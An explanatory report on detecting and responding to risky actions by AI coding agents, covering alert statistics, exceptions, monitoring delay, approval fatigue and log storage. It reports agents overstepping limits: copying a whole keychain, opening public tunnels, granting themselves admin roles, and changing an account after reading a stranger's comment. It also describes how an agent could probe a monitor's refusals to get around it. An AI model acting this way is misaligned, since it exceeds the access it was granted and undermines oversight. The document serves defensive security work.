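In *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, Fishbein (2026) reviewed 16.9 million alerts for the security company Intezer and found that about 73,000 (0.43%) were related to AI. The report's figures of 685% growth and 94.1% noise are easy to misread.

The 685% growth figure covers all AI-related alerts between February and June 2026. Coding agents dominate the data, but it also includes sign-ins to consumer AI tools and phishing emails that use AI companies' names. Fishbein applies the figure both to the number of these alerts and to their share of all alerts. Both can be right only if the total number of alerts stayed the same. The report's conclusion gives the growth as 18-fold in six months and does not explain the difference.

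Fishbein defines noise as legitimate activity that set off a rule written before AI agents existed. The 94.1% is a share of alerts, not a false positive rate, which would also count harmless activity that raised no alert. Another 5.8% were risks, meaning a genuine exposure without a compromise, such as an agent running with its permission prompts turned off. Real attacks made up 0.02%, or about 15 alerts. The clearest were phishing emails, and a company's own agent carried out none of the attacks. The data therefore contain no confirmed case of an agent turning from scanning to changing accounts, so they can't show whether a rule would catch one.

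Intezer sells automated alert triage and advertises it in its *Analysis of over 25M security alerts* (2026), so the company benefits if customers believe that false alarms are overwhelming them. Still, Fishbein's first recommendation is to fix the noisiest old rules, which a team can do without buying anything.

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes the same problem in a week of data from Windows machines in June 2026. One agent set off a rule against credential theft by decrypting saved browser data to automate a browsing session. Another tried to download an ordinary Python installer and switched to a second Windows tool when Sophos' software blocked the first. Sophos notes that changing methods after a block used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script. Harmless agents now do it routinely, so a rule that counts refused calls needs a higher threshold for agents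 than for older programs.

High severity labels don't help much in sorting these alerts. In Fishbein's data, a single rule at a single customer produced 55% of the alerts with a "critical" verdict. A coding agent setting up a developer's command line triggered them.

### How exceptions create blind spots

The quickest way to silence these alerts is to ignore anything that a known coding agent started. By Fishbein's figures, an exception for every AI-related alert would remove about 68,700 false alarms but also hide about 4,200 genuine exposures. In one of those exposures, an agent opened a tunnel from a laptop to the public internet. Another agent copied every password in a Mac's keychain to a temporary file because it needed one token. The exception would also cover a hijacked agent, because it is the same trusted program.

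Elastic describes a harder case from July 2026. A Claude Code session on a developer's Mac sent login details to a temporary public address, opened a tunnel to a local service and installed a background program to keep the tunnel running. The evidence fitted both an intrusion and a developer managing a private dashboard remotely. Elastic advises teams not to close such alerts automatically just because a coding agent is involved. It treats an agent starting another program as background information, to be examined only when secrets, tunnels or lasting changes also appear.

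An exception is safer when it names a specific action as well as the program. For example, a team could exempt one agent's signed installer from a ransomware rule and keep the rule for everything else the agent runs. The exception should have an end date, and the system should still log matching events. Before enabling the exception, the team can test it against past incidents and staged misuse to see what it would have hidden.

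Limits on repeated alerts have a similar effect. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock High Risk Filesystem or Execution Tool Invocation* (2026) is a rule for models run on Amazon's Bedrock service. It searches prompts for text such as the names of command-line programs, which coding assistants use all the time. After one alert, the rule suppresses others for the same user and cloud account for an hour, so if a harmless prompt triggers it at 9:00, a harmful one at 9:20 raises no new alert.

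Automatic triage can also hide alerts. Intezer's platform classified 79.8% of the AI-related alerts as benign but closed 81.7% without showing them to an analyst, so at least 1.9%, or about 1,400 alerts, were closed without a benign verdict. Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you* reports that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as low-severity alerts, and argues that teams should no longer skip such alerts. The other 99% or so began as higher-severity alerts, so a small team is right to start with those. It can check a random sample of the rest to find out what it is missing.

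### Delay

Even a correct alert may come too late. The log record has to reach the central store, the rule has to run, and then someone has to read the alert and act on it.

Elastic's Bedrock rule runs every 10 minutes, so a record may wait that long before the rule checks it. Splunk's rule runs once an hour on data at least 10 minutes old, so the wait is 10 to 70 minutes. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An agent could therefore keep working for an hour after detection even if staff are notified and respond within these targets.

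An account change takes much less time. In the shop example, it takes one request, call 7. OpenAI's agents created an administrator account 13 minutes after getting an administrator token. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an attacker who used AI and gained admin access in less time than one interval of Elastic's rule.

Human response is usually the longest part of the delay, so running a rule every minute instead of every ten makes little difference if nobody opens the alert for hours. SANS cites a 2025 survey in which security teams never investigated nearly half of their alerts. It also notes that attackers take 48 minutes on average to move beyond the first system they enter, while responses take hours or days.

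How much delay a team can accept depends on whether it can undo the change. An hour's delay is harmless when the change is a new display name, but it may give someone time to reset the password when the change is a new recovery address. A team cannot undo the publication of an API key at all. On 19 and 20 July, OpenAI's responders deleted a new administrator account about eight hours after an agent had created it, but deleting an account does not reverse what someone did with it.

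A service can also give its defenders more time by delaying account changes. It could wait a day before a new recovery address takes effect and notify the old address immediately, or keep deleted accounts for a month. An alert that takes an hour would then arrive in time. The delay would mainly hurt people who have lost access to their old address and need the new one right away.

### Four responses and their costs

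When a signal appears, a team can record it, alert someone, hold the action until a person approves it, or stop the session.

| Response | Cost if the session is harmless | Result if it is misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Record | A little storage | Harm continues until someone searches the log |
| Alert | Minutes of an analyst's time | Harm continues until someone acts |
| Hold for approval | A delay and an interruption | No harm from that action, if the person refuses it |
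| Stop the session | Lost or half-finished work | No further harm from that session, but earlier harm remains |

Interrupting an agent is worthwhile when the expected harm it prevents exceeds the expected cost of interrupting harmless work:

```
p × H  >  (1 − p) × C

p = the chance that the signal is real
H = the harm that the response would prevent
C = the cost of interrupting a harmless session
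```

At a precision of 0.13%, H has to be more than about 770 times C, so stopping every session that XGBoost flags would only make sense if misuse were catastrophic and interruptions did little harm. At a precision of one half, H only has to exceed C. Delay also matters, because H includes only the harm that can still be prevented when the response takes effect. Zavrak's detector scores a session after it has ended, which is too late to stop it.

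C can be large when an agent is stopped mid-task. Suppose an agent is replacing a password that several programs share. If it has changed the password but not yet updated the programs, stopping it causes an outage. A customer-record migration that stops halfway may leave some records in both systems and others in neither. A team can reduce C by blocking new writes first, letting the agent finish reading, and having a person complete or reverse the change. For tasks that must not stop halfway, the agent should get approval before the first step.

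Stopping a session also fails to revoke any credential the agent has already shared. And if one suspicious call is enough to stop a scanner, anyone who can post a comment that provokes such a call can keep the scanner from finishing.

Auto mode uses a milder block. It refuses the single call, gives the agent the reason and tells it to look for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software hands the decision to a person, or ends the run if no person is available. This is a sensible default for coding, where there is often another way to do the job. It is less suitable for an agent under an attacker's influence, because the agent can learn something from each refusal about what the check allows.

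### Approval fatigue

Holding an action for approval works only if the person reads the request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone does not prove that users are careless.

Anthropic therefore tested how well people notice a dangerous prompt. It had 1,053 paid testers use the agent, and in each session it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so they may have been less careful. Anthropic also has a product to promote.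 But neither problem easily explains why refusals fell during a session.

Too many prompts can also lead people to remove the check. In the same data, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

The remedy is to ask for approval less often and for more important actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million tool calls and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so asking about those alone would mean one prompt per 125 calls. A language model made these judgements, and privacy limits prevented the researchers from checking them against the underlying data. The 0.8% is also an average over very different jobs. The study counts an email to a customer as irreversible, so a support agent would still need approval for every ticket. For that agent, the team can limit approval requests to emails whose recipient is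 not the record's owner.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Plans may be wrong more often than single commands, but people can also see from a plan what they are agreeing to. An approval request for call 7 should therefore show the account, the old and new email addresses, and the fact that the agent chose the new address after reading a stranger's comment.

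### A default response for each signal

The defaults below assume that the team can check a call before it runs. If the team has only logs, an urgent alert replaces each hold.

| Signal | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Account change by an agent that should only read | Hold | Rare in harmless work, and may lock out the owner |
| Other write by such an agent | Alert | Often a new but legitimate task, and usually reversible |
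| Sensitive read, then an outbound write | Record | Common in ordinary work |
| The same, with the sensitive text in the write | Hold | Rarely a coincidence, and nobody can take back published data |
| Cloud metadata request by an agent with no need for it | Stop | Few harmless explanations, and stolen credentials work outside the session |
| Other unapproved internal host | Alert | May be a test or a wrong setting |
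| Scanning, then an account change | Hold | An alert would come after the change |
| Departure from a baseline, or a high score for the whole session | Record | Too many false alarms, unless another signal appears |
| Repeated blocks | Stop and call a person | The agent may be looking for a way around the control |

A refused attempt doesn't need a hold, because nothing changed. An alert is enough if the agent tried to change an account, and a record is enough for most other refusals.

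If the shop had used these defaults, the engineer would have received an approval request for call 5, with the API key visible in the proposed comment. The engineer would then have received an alert on call 6 and a second approval request for the new email address. Refusing the first request would have kept the key private, and a careful engineer would probably have ended the session there. With alerts alone, the key would have been public before anyone knew about it.

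Anthropic describes a case in which one of its staff asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the call because the role did not match the request. No attacker was involved, and the staff member might well have approved the call if a prompt had named only the role.

The table's defaults are a starting point, and a team should change one when its own data doesn't support it. If a signal puts 200 harmless sessions on hold each day, people will start approving them without reading, and the signal should go back to only raising an alert until someone has narrowed what triggers it. An agent that has only the permissions it needs will trigger fewer of these signals.

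### Full content, privacy and storage

Several of these defaults, such as the hold on call 5, depend on recording what the agent sent and received. Zavrak's detectors did much worse with metadata alone, but Zavrak accepts that metadata-only detection may be the only option where privacy rules forbid inspecting content.

But logging full content also makes the log a target for attackers, because it holds customers' records, employees' questions and working credentials. In Elastic's July case, login details appeared in the recorded command lines, so even a team that logs only commands may be storing passwords. Elastic's Bedrock rule includes the prompt and the model's answer in each alert, so everyone who handles alerts can see them.

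In their autonomy study, Anthropic's researchers could not confirm that the model had labelled tool calls correctly, because privacy limits kept them from reading the calls. A security team with the same limits would have trouble telling true alerts from false ones.

Deciding whether to block a call may require less content than investigating it later. Auto mode's main check receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results or the agent's explanations. Anthropic found that adding the results and explanations made the check perform worse in the company's test of agents that overstep their instructions. Leaving out results also prevents text on a web page from influencing the check directly. But the check then cannot be used to trace where a value came from, which an investigator would need to know.

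If each of the 100,000 daily sessions has 50 calls, and each call carries 10 kilobytes of arguments and results, the log needs 50 gigabytes of new storage a day, or about 18 terabytes a year. Storing only metadata, at half a kilobyte a call, would take a twentieth of that. Zavrak's detectors read at most the first 512 characters of each argument or result, so short excerpts might be enough for much of the detection, but they would often leave out the sentence that explains an incident.

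A workable compromise is to keep metadata for a year or more and full content for about a month, in a separate store that few people can open. The software can store recognisable secrets as hashes. However, Anthropic took about seven months to notice its January incident, and by then the content would have been gone. Keeping full content longer for any session that changed an account or raised a signal reduces that risk. It adds little storage, because account changes are a small part of most agents' work, and it preserves the sessions an investigator is most likely to need.
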